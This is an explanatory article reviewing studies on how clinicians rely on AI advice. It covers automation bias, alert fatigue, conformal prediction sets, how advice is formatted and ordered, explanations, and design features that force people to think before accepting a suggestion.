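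The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum that a common DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7 percent), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate that agreed with it. In 29, an expert who had been wrong without the AI gave a right estimate that agreed with it. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

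The 7 percent is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right. So it can't be compared with the figure from the dermatology study, where physicians followed about a third of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer. Some of the 38 errors may just reflect day-to-day variation in an expert's estimates of the same image.

Time pressure did not make these errors more common, since there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The average estimate in these cases was off by 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, a rough interval for the difference runs from −4 to 21 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

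The evidence that time pressure increases reliance is stronger. An expert who first estimates 40 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 20 and settles on 30 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this movement as anchoring, but moving halfway toward a competent adviser is often sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either alone. A better sign of bias is that experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, though less far.

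### How much harm does wrong advice do?

These experiments tell us what happens when the AI is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know how often it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in 30 percent of suggestions, and Qazi and colleagues in half of the recommendations that one group received. Many tools are wrong much less often. The overall error rate with a tool is:

> errors with the tool = (share of advice that is right × error rate after right advice) + (share that is wrong × error rate after wrong advice)

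To judge whether the tool does harm, we also need the error rate without advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured error rates with no advice, right advice and wrong advice. The researchers asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine simulated patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one dangerous for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients. For another three, it warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

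Students failed to catch the dangerous medicine in 49.1 percent of cases without alerts, 8.3 percent with right alerts and 77.8 percent with wrong ones. They withheld the safe medicine in 7.4 percent of cases without alerts, 5.3 percent with right alerts and 64.3 percent with wrong ones. They made these errors even though the researchers had told them to double-check alerts against a drug reference built into the software.

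The next table applies these rates to software that is wrong for 2, 10 or 30 percent of patients.

| Per 1,000 simulated patients | Dangerous medicines missed | Safe medicines withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 491 | 74 |
| Software wrong for 2% | 97 | 65 |
| Software wrong for 10% | 152 | 112 |
| Software wrong for 30% | 291 | 230 |

Even software that is wrong for 30 percent of patients would prevent 200 missed dangers per 1,000 patients. It would have to be wrong for about 59 percent before students missed more dangers with it than without it. Students were poor at finding dangerous medicines on their own, so the help from correct alerts outweighed the harm from many wrong ones.

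The result is much worse for safe medicines, which students seldom withheld even without alerts. Correct alerts could therefore prevent few mistakes, and software that is wrong for more than about 3.5 percent of patients would do harm overall. A rate of wrong advice that is acceptable for one kind of error can thus be too high for another.

The balance also depends on how common the danger is. Every simulated patient had a dangerous medicine on the list. If only 50 of 1,000 real patients did, and the software were wrong for 10 percent of all patients, it would prevent about 17 missed dangers but lead clinicians to withhold about 38 more safe medicines. That may still be worthwhile if the dangerous medicines could kill and the safe ones have good substitutes.

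*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains that people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable. In this experiment, the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them, which gave students some reason to stay watchful. They might miss a larger share of errors with a more reliable tool. But if the software is wrong for 2 percent of patients, the number of missed dangers would rise only from 97 to about 101 per 1,000, even if students missed every danger it failed to flag.

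We can make a similar estimate from the trial by Qazi and colleagues. If each wrong recommendation lowered the score on that case by about 28 points, the average score would fall by 0.6 points with 2 percent of recommendations wrong, 2.8 points with 10 percent wrong and 8.4 points with 30 percent wrong. These losses are relative to receiving the unaltered recommendations, not to working without AI.

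However, an AI's average error rate doesn't show which patients its errors affect. It may be wrong for 2 percent of patients overall but for 20 percent of those with a rare condition or from a population poorly represented in its training data. Those patients could be worse off with the tool even if most others benefit.

### Why people dismiss alerts

False alerts also affect how people treat true ones. In the validation described earlier, only 12 percent of alerts from Epic's sepsis model were correct, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 88 percent of the time. If each alert took five minutes to check, checking 100 would take more than eight hours and find 12 patients with sepsis. That might be worthwhile, but a nurse with other patients waiting will mostly notice the 88 checks that found nothing, so even careful staff can develop alert fatigue.

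Override rates vary widely. In the Kenyan trial, officers did not follow 232 of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed. In the prescribing experiment, students kept the dangerous medicine in only 8.3 percent of cases where the alert was correct, but they saw few alerts, and half of those alerts were about real dangers. Short experiments like this one probably underestimate alert fatigue.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a US hospital system who read more than 100,000 scans after the hospitals introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the AI reported. By the second year, they rejected 12 percent. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

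This fall could mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the AI, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Alert fatigue comes from repeated false alarms, but people can also turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a few mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had first watched the algorithm make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, mentions both algorithm aversion and automation bias as risks of using AI.

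Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what seems to be the opposite. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people moved on average about 45 percent of the way toward the algorithm's advice, whereas they usually move only about 30 percent of the way toward advice.

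The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had watched the algorithm fail, and most participants in the later experiments had not. The comparisons also differ. A doctor may trust an algorithm more than an unknown colleague but still trust their own judgment more than either. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

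Doctors generally say they would keep their own view over an AI's. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviewed 18 studies in which 64 to 86 percent of respondents said a physician who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgment or ask a senior colleague. But such statements may be a poor guide to behavior. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' attitudes toward AI did not predict how closely they followed its labels.

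### Underweighting and double counting in radiology

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how professionals combine AI advice with their own judgment. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various problems on chest X-rays, with or without predictions from CheXpert, a model from 2019. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert did not use. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

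CheXpert was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18 percent closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. The clinical history improved their accuracy by 4 percent, so they were able to use new information.

The average combined improvements in some cases with declines in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of a problem, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. They also did better with it when they were unsure themselves, but worse when they had been confident that the patient didn't have the problem.

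To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model based on log odds, the logarithm of the odds. Log odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence can simply be added together. The model that best fitted the radiologists' estimates was roughly:

> log odds after advice = (0.88 × log odds before advice) + (0.26 × evidence from the AI)

If a radiologist reasoned perfectly, both weights would be 1, and the radiologist would count only the information the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists departed from this in two ways.

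The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20 percent chance of fluid in the lung (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by four. The radiologist should then put the chance at 50 percent. With full weight on their own view and a weight of 0.26 on the AI, they would reach only about 26 percent.

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists perform worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who makes only this mistake still benefits from the advice, because they adjust their judgment in the right direction but not far enough.

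The harm comes from radiologists updating their estimates as if the AI's prediction were independent of what they had already seen. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction adds less information than an independent opinion would.

This can even lead a radiologist to revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients, and the AI gives a probability of 30 percent for an X-ray with a faint shadow. If the AI usually gives much higher probabilities to patients who have both the shadow and the condition, 30 percent is evidence against the condition, and a radiologist who has already allowed for the shadow should lower their estimate. A radiologist who only compares the 30 percent with the 10 percent average would raise it instead. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their estimates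 on average, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

The weight of 0.26 probably doesn't apply everywhere. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with AI recommendations, also finds that people give AI too little weight. But the pathology experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own (0.44 and 0.55), although that model measured weight differently. CheXpert is also old, and ignoring a stronger AI would do more harm. The problem of overlap would remain for any AI that works from the same image or notes as the clinician.

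### Why a remedy for one error can worsen the other

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the CheXpert experiment, said in a press release from RSNA (2025), a radiology society, that the field was "stuck between distrust and dependence". It is hard to reduce one without increasing the other, because clinicians don't know which advice is wrong when they receive it. A warning that AI makes mistakes may make them doubt its correct advice too.

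In the earlier example of 100 cases, the doctor adopted right advice in 12 of 20 cases and resisted wrong advice in 7 of 10. Suppose a warning makes the doctor 10 percentage points less likely to accept any advice that contradicts their own answer. They would then resist wrong advice in 8 cases but adopt right advice in only 10. The warning would prevent one error and cause two, so it would do harm overall. The same warning would help if the AI were less accurate than the doctor, with only the doctor right in 20 cases and only the AI right in 10.

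A remedy that encourages trust can also lead professionals to follow wrong advice. In the dermatology study, physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's answer accepted more right advice but also more wrong advice. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge an alert may help them overlook fewer true warnings, but it also interrupts them for every false one.

To reduce both errors, a remedy must help people tell right advice from wrong. An experiment that tests only wrong advice can't show whether a remedy does this. If doctors reject more planted errors after a training course, they may have become better at judging the AI's advice, or they may be rejecting more of it whether it is right or wrong.

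### Do experience and training help?

More experienced professionals usually resist wrong advice better. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. On those scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. These samples are small, with only 30 readings per group.

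Experts may resist false findings simply because they pay less attention to AI. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years in the field gave the AI's estimate less weight, which would protect them from its errors but also reduce its benefit. In the mammography experiment, however, the most experienced radiologists resisted more wrong suggestions with no obvious loss on the right ones. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time.

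But in the chest X-ray experiment, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would be among the 48 percent who improved with the AI.

Telling people to check the AI has little effect. Skitka gave 144 students one of three kinds of training. Students told they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those also taught about automation bias followed 2.59. Even this training did not reduce the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them, and adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference. Skitka reports no separate results for right instructions, so the students taught about automation bias may also have ignored more of those.

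The trial with AI-trained physicians had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the 20-hour course helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. A better test would randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice.

Telling professionals how accurate an AI is isn't enough to make them use its advice well either. Before the chest X-ray experiment began, the radiologists learned how CheXpert's performance compared with that of radiologists and saw its predictions for 50 example patients. They still gave its predictions too little weight and counted the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that radiologists with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more from the AI.

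## Should the AI offer several options or one recommendation?

A list of options might reduce both errors. The right answer can be on the list even when the AI's first choice is wrong, and a person who has to choose among several answers can't just accept the one the AI gives. But a list also leaves more of the work to the person, who may choose badly.

Suppose a patient has a swollen, painful calf. An AI estimates a 55 percent chance of a skin infection, 25 percent of a blood clot, 12 percent of a torn muscle and 8 percent of a burst cyst. The software could present these estimates in several ways.

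| Format | What the doctor has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer: infection | Accept or reject it | The doctor anchors on infection and never considers a clot |
| Ranked list, likeliest first | Compare the options and decide how far down to look | The doctor favors the first item, or forgets that the right answer may be missing |
| Unranked list | Compare all the options without knowing which the AI favors | The doctor spends time on unlikely options |
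| List with reasons for and against each option | Weigh the evidence | The doctor has no time to read it, or the evidence is wrong |

If people always choose from the list, their accuracy is:

> accuracy with a list = share of lists that contain the right answer × share of those lists from which the person picks it

For patients like this one, "infection" alone is right 55 percent of the time, and a list of infection and clot contains the right answer 80 percent of the time. A doctor choosing from the list is right more often than one who always accepts "infection" only if they pick the right answer from more than 69 percent of the lists that contain it. A longer list contains the right answer more often but makes it harder to pick out.

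### How conformal prediction builds a list

A list can have a fixed length, such as three items, or grow when the AI is less certain. Conformal prediction varies the length so that the lists, called prediction sets, contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It needs past cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use to train the AI. Suppose a hospital has 99 such cases and a target of 90 percent.

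1. For each past case, the hospital looks up the probability that the AI gave to the true diagnosis.
2. It subtracts this probability from 1 to get a score. If the AI gave the true diagnosis 70 percent, the score is 0.30. If it gave only 5 percent, the score is 0.95, so high scores mark the cases where the AI did badly.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. (The rule is to multiply the target by the number of cases plus one, and 0.9 × 100 is 90.)
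4. If that score is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis for a new patient that has a probability of at least 0.15.

For the patient with the swollen calf, the set contains infection and clot. Another patient's set would contain only one diagnosis if that diagnosis had a 90 percent probability, or five if each had a 20 percent probability.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list.

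This argument doesn't require the AI's probabilities to be accurate, which is useful because they often aren't. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI screening for retinal disease, lists based on some models' uncorrected probabilities contained the right answer in at most 37 percent of cases. Conformal prediction brought the rate close to the target. The method still works with a poor model, but the lists tend to be long.

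### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90 percent is an average over similar patients, not the probability for an individual patient. If the sets contain the right answer for 95 percent of 900 easy cases and 45 percent of 100 hard ones, the average is still 90 percent. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) found a similar problem with images of abdominal organs. A standard method met its overall target but offered more than one option for only 10 of 17,778 images, and it missed the right answer too often on the images where the model was least certain.

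A set with one item is especially easy to misread as a confident recommendation. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that the guarantee doesn't control the accuracy of one-item sets. Suppose 10 of 100 sets miss the correct answer. If 50 of the 100 sets have one item and all ten misses are among them, those 50 sets are only 80 percent accurate.

The average also covers every set of past cases the hospital might have used. With only 99 past cases, one hospital's actual rate could easily be anywhere from about 83 to 95 percent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore argues that the method is valuable only with a large enough set of past cases. Even then, the guarantee can fail if the population changes, for instance when a hospital starts treating patients from another region.

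The method also doesn't account for how much harm a missed diagnosis would do. If the clot had been the diagnosis with a 12 percent probability, the set would have left it out, although no doctor should ignore that much risk of a clot that could travel to the lungs. And a set without probabilities doesn't show that infection is twice as likely as a clot, which the doctor needs to know to weigh the risks.

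Prediction sets can also include implausible answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with several experts' labels for the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the right category but often also included unlikely ones.

### Do people choose well from these sets?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested this with 450 members of the public. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, judged the emotion in an online comment, or classified a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants could choose an answer that wasn't on the list.

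People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three options on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they scored 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with three options. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 items depending on the task. They helped most when they contained a single item, so much of their advantage came from cases where the software in effect gave one recommendation. Since no group always received one answer, the experiment can't show whether sets of varying size are better than a single recommendation.

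The model alone scored 67.2 percent on emotions, about 8 points more than people who used its conformal sets. The sets contained the right emotion 91.8 percent of the time. By the formula above, when the right emotion was in the set, people picked it at most 64 percent of the time. They would have needed to pick it about 73 percent of the time to match the model.

### When it helps to forbid other choices

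If people are allowed to choose an option outside the AI's list, they have to judge when the list is wrong, and they find that same judgment hard with a single recommendation. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) therefore proposed requiring them to choose from the list, but tested the idea only in simulations.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a system that gives people a set of possible answers. The 2,751 online participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and chair. People were 76.0 percent accurate without help, and the model was 84.8 percent accurate. In the strict version of the system, participants could choose only from the set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any category. Participants were more accurate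 with the strict version at every setting that was a serious candidate for use.

Requiring people to choose from the AI's list helps only if it adds more right answers than it removes. People are certain to be wrong if they choose outside a list that contains the right answer, or if they must choose from a list that lacks it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 lists contain the right answer. When people are free to choose, they go outside 90 of those 900 lists, and they find the right answer in 40 of the 100 cases where the list lacks it. If the software forbids other choices and people then pick correctly from 70 percent of those 90 lists, they gain 63 right answers and lose 40. But if they had gone outside only 30 of the lists that contained the right answer, the same 70 percent rate would gain them 21 and they would still lose 40, so the rule would do harm.

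Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that participants in the lenient version failed with a good list more often than they succeeded despite a bad one. This supports the explanation only roughly, because the failures include people who picked a wrong item from a good list, whom the rule wouldn't help. The strict version's higher accuracy doesn't depend on this count.

Restricting people to the AI's list is therefore most useful when the list almost always contains the right answer and the person knows little that the AI doesn't. The participants saw the same photographs as the model, but a doctor may have found something while examining the patient that rules out every option on the list. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to limit how often the restriction makes someone wrong who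 would have been right alone. It finds a trade-off between limiting this harm and raising average accuracy.

Restricting people's choices can produce synergy even when the AI is much better than the person. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they repeatedly chose where to fight a forest fire. The software let them choose only among places that the AI rated close to the best. At the best setting, they scored about 30 percent better than people without help and 2.3 percent better than the AI alone. The researchers tried about 45 levels of restriction, so luck may explain part of the 2.3 percent advantage over the AI. The participants in both this game and the photograph task were members of the public, and neither task required professional training.

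### Comparisons with doctors

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis patients in complex written cases. Each physician received one randomly chosen kind of AI advice: one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five specialists had rated all the possible treatments in advance, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating.

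| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference was between giving one recommendation and listing options to avoid, so the trial doesn't establish that giving one recommendation is better than listing options to consider or using no AI. But it is evidence against the common assumption that a list protects doctors from bad advice.

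The AI did poorly on these cases, but physicians who saw its single recommendation did far better than if they had followed it. Many chose a neighboring treatment, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different decision about drugs. They did this in 39 percent of the cases with a poor recommendation and 21 percent of those with a good one. Physicians who saw options to consider moved toward good and poor options about equally. One complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation is easier to read and leaves physicians more attention for the patient.

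This result may not carry over to diagnosis, because a doctor can give somewhat less fluid than the AI recommends but can't choose a diagnosis halfway between an infection and a clot.

Offering more options can also make doctors more willing to change a treatment plan. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a randomized trial with 402 physicians, 62 percent switched to an alternative treatment when an alert offered two or more, compared with 44 percent when it offered one. All the alternatives were appropriate, so the trial does not show whether more options help doctors tell good advice from bad. Doctors may have switched more often partly because more options gave them more chances to find an acceptable one.

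### Order and defaults

Hospital software offers doctors order sets, which are lists of the usual tests and treatments for a diagnosis. It can also preselect an item, which is then ordered unless the doctor removes it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes a study in which researchers tried to get doctors to order more platelet count tests after blood transfusions. Doctors ordered the test for 7 percent of patients before the researchers changed the default, 59.4 percent afterward, and 7.5 percent once the researchers changed it back. The return to 7.5 percent suggests that the doctors had accepted the default rather than become convinced that the test was useful. All nine default changes in the review altered what doctors ordered.

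Leaving an item off a menu can have a similar effect. In *The effect of a test ordering software intervention*, a randomized trial, family doctors ordered fewer unnecessary tests after researchers removed those tests from a shortcut menu. Colored recommendations that the doctors could ignore had no significant effect. Neither study tested AI, but doctors would probably accept an AI's defaults, including wrong ones, just as readily.

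The evidence on how the order of options affects choices comes from outside medicine. *Nudging Healthy Choices in Food Search Through Visual Attractiveness* cites research in which people were more likely to choose the first items on a list or, with food, sometimes the last. A doctor might pick the first diagnosis because of its position, or because the AI lists the most likely diagnosis first. To tell which, researchers would have to show different doctors the same diagnoses in different orders.

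*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to put the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, to preselect it. Ranking the options gives the doctor useful information, but preselecting a diagnosis would turn the list back into a single recommendation, which a busy doctor could accept by doing nothing.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that AI should help people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer and defending it. Miller calls this evaluative AI. For example, a doctor might ask for the evidence for and against a clot, then for and against an infection. The software may also suggest hypotheses or filter out unlikely ones. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working example that shows which features of a skin image count for and against each diagnosis.

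The experimental results are mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people made more accurate decisions with evidence alone than with a recommendation and an explanation. They followed wrong advice less often, but also used right advice slightly less. However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in performance, and participants engaged little with the evidence. That study added a group without AI and a group given both a recommendation and evidence.

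Participants in the first of these studies also relied more on the evidence they saw than on their own background knowledge. That is worrying for medicine, where doctors' own knowledge is a main reason to involve them. An AI that chooses which evidence to show can mislead people without recommending anything, for example by leaving out a patient's recent long flight when the doctor asks about a blood clot.

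### Matching the format to the task

A single recommendation is best when the AI is usually right when it disagrees with the doctor, when time is short, or when the doctor can adjust the advice, as with a dose. For diagnosis, a short list is more useful if the AI's first answer is often wrong but its second or third is right, especially when a further test can show which is correct. If the list includes an infection and a clot, for example, the doctor can order an ultrasound scan to look for the clot. A dangerous diagnosis that a test can rule out may also belong on the list even when its probability is below the cutoff.

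Evidence for and against each option takes longer to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends it for high-stakes decisions where the person has time to explore, which would suit a planned cancer treatment better than a cardiac arrest. Preselected items are best kept for orders that nearly every patient with the condition needs. (The law may also treat a list of options differently from a directive.)

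These recommendations rest more on reasoning than on direct comparisons. The sepsis trial compared formats for treatment advice, not diagnosis, and its AI was weak on the cases tested. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, compared physicians who had a list of possible diagnoses with physicians who had none, so their study can't show whether a list is better than a single answer. A more useful trial would take one model's advice on the same patients and show it to doctors as a single diagnosis, a ranked list, an unranked list or a conformal set. It should include enough cases where the model's first answer is wrong to show whether doctors find the right one further down the list.

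## Which other design choices help people use advice well?

Designers also decide whether to show advice, when to show it, and what to show with it. The best choices would help people tell right advice from wrong, not just change how often they follow the AI.

### Who should answer first?

In the pooled clinical studies, results were better when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they answered first, but the studies also differed in other ways. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders directly.

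In one study, 70 US physicians received up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Twenty-seven of them pasted each case into the AI and read its analysis before answering. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise.

The AI could also synthesize the two sets of answers in a table that listed each possible diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had suggested it, and summarized the evidence for and against it. If only the AI had suggested a tear in the aorta, for example, the physician would see that, along with any findings that didn't fit that diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with the AI.

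Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the analysis. The interval for the difference in final scores ran from −1.7 to 7.6 points, so the trial doesn't show which order is better overall. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would most affect a patient's care, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

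The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it. By contrast, in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, physicians who used GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone.

Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement, but no group in their trial used the ordinary chatbot. Their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8 percent had never used it, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial. Every physician was told to paste in the whole case, so the results depended less on skill at prompting. The synthesis may not have mattered much, because it was optional in the AI-first group, which scored at least as well.

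When physicians answered first, the AI's diagnoses tended to shift toward theirs, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had seen them and 3 percent when it had not. An AI that repeats a physician's mistakes can't correct them, so software that asks the physician to go first should generate the AI's analysis before showing it the physician's answers.

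### Do explanations expose the AI's mistakes?

Explanations should help clinicians reject advice based on bad reasons. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial that tested this with 457 hospital clinicians. They made diagnoses from written cases and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, and an AI rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half also saw a heatmap, a colored overlay showing which parts of the X-ray most influenced the AI.

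The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this. The table, based on figures from The Hospitalist, shows how much accuracy changed from a baseline of 73 percent.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
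|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice. A heatmap shows where the AI found its evidence but not why that evidence matters, so the clinician must recognize that a highlighted collarbone is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction, and only to 88.5 percent when they also saw an image explanation.

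Explanations in words have looked more promising. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases with scans. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, its ranked list of five diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning had an accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

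Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors, but their data offer little support for that. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the plain output. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80 percent of diagnoses right instead of 75. In the cases where its accuracy didn't vary with the format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. The explanations may have helped mainly by making correct advice more persuasive, which is still useful when the AI is accurate.

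(The ranked list did worst when its first diagnosis was wrong. Radiologists then gave that diagnosis in at least 63 percent of cases, which is more evidence that a list doesn't reliably protect people from the AI's first choice.)

Newer systems can also search guidelines or use a medical calculator and show the user each step. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes physicians trust an AI more. Three physicians reviewed how OpenAI's o3 model with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o answered 315 exam-style cases. They preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 84 percent of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

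When o3 was wrong, physicians still ranked its answer first of the three in 23.9 percent of cases if it had tools and 27.4 percent if it didn't. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so ranking an answer first doesn't mean they would have followed it.

It is also hard to tell from the ranking whether the visible steps improved trust. The model, o3, was right in 35 percent of cases with tools and about 22 percent without them, so physicians may simply have recognized better answers. In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the reasoning with tools, they did so because o3 had misapplied the evidence it found. As with CORA's citations in the dermatology study, a real source did not guarantee a correct conclusion.

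*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found the same risk more widely. Explanations can increase trust in recommendations, including wrong ones.

### Delays and warnings

People may ignore explanations because checking them takes effort. Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick decisions to make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. One required people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

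Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of cases and always explained its suggestion. When the AI was wrong, participants answered 8 percent of questions correctly if they saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and 27 percent if they had one of the forcing functions. Participants without AI answered 49 percent of the same questions correctly, so the forcing functions removed less than half of the harm caused by the wrong suggestions.

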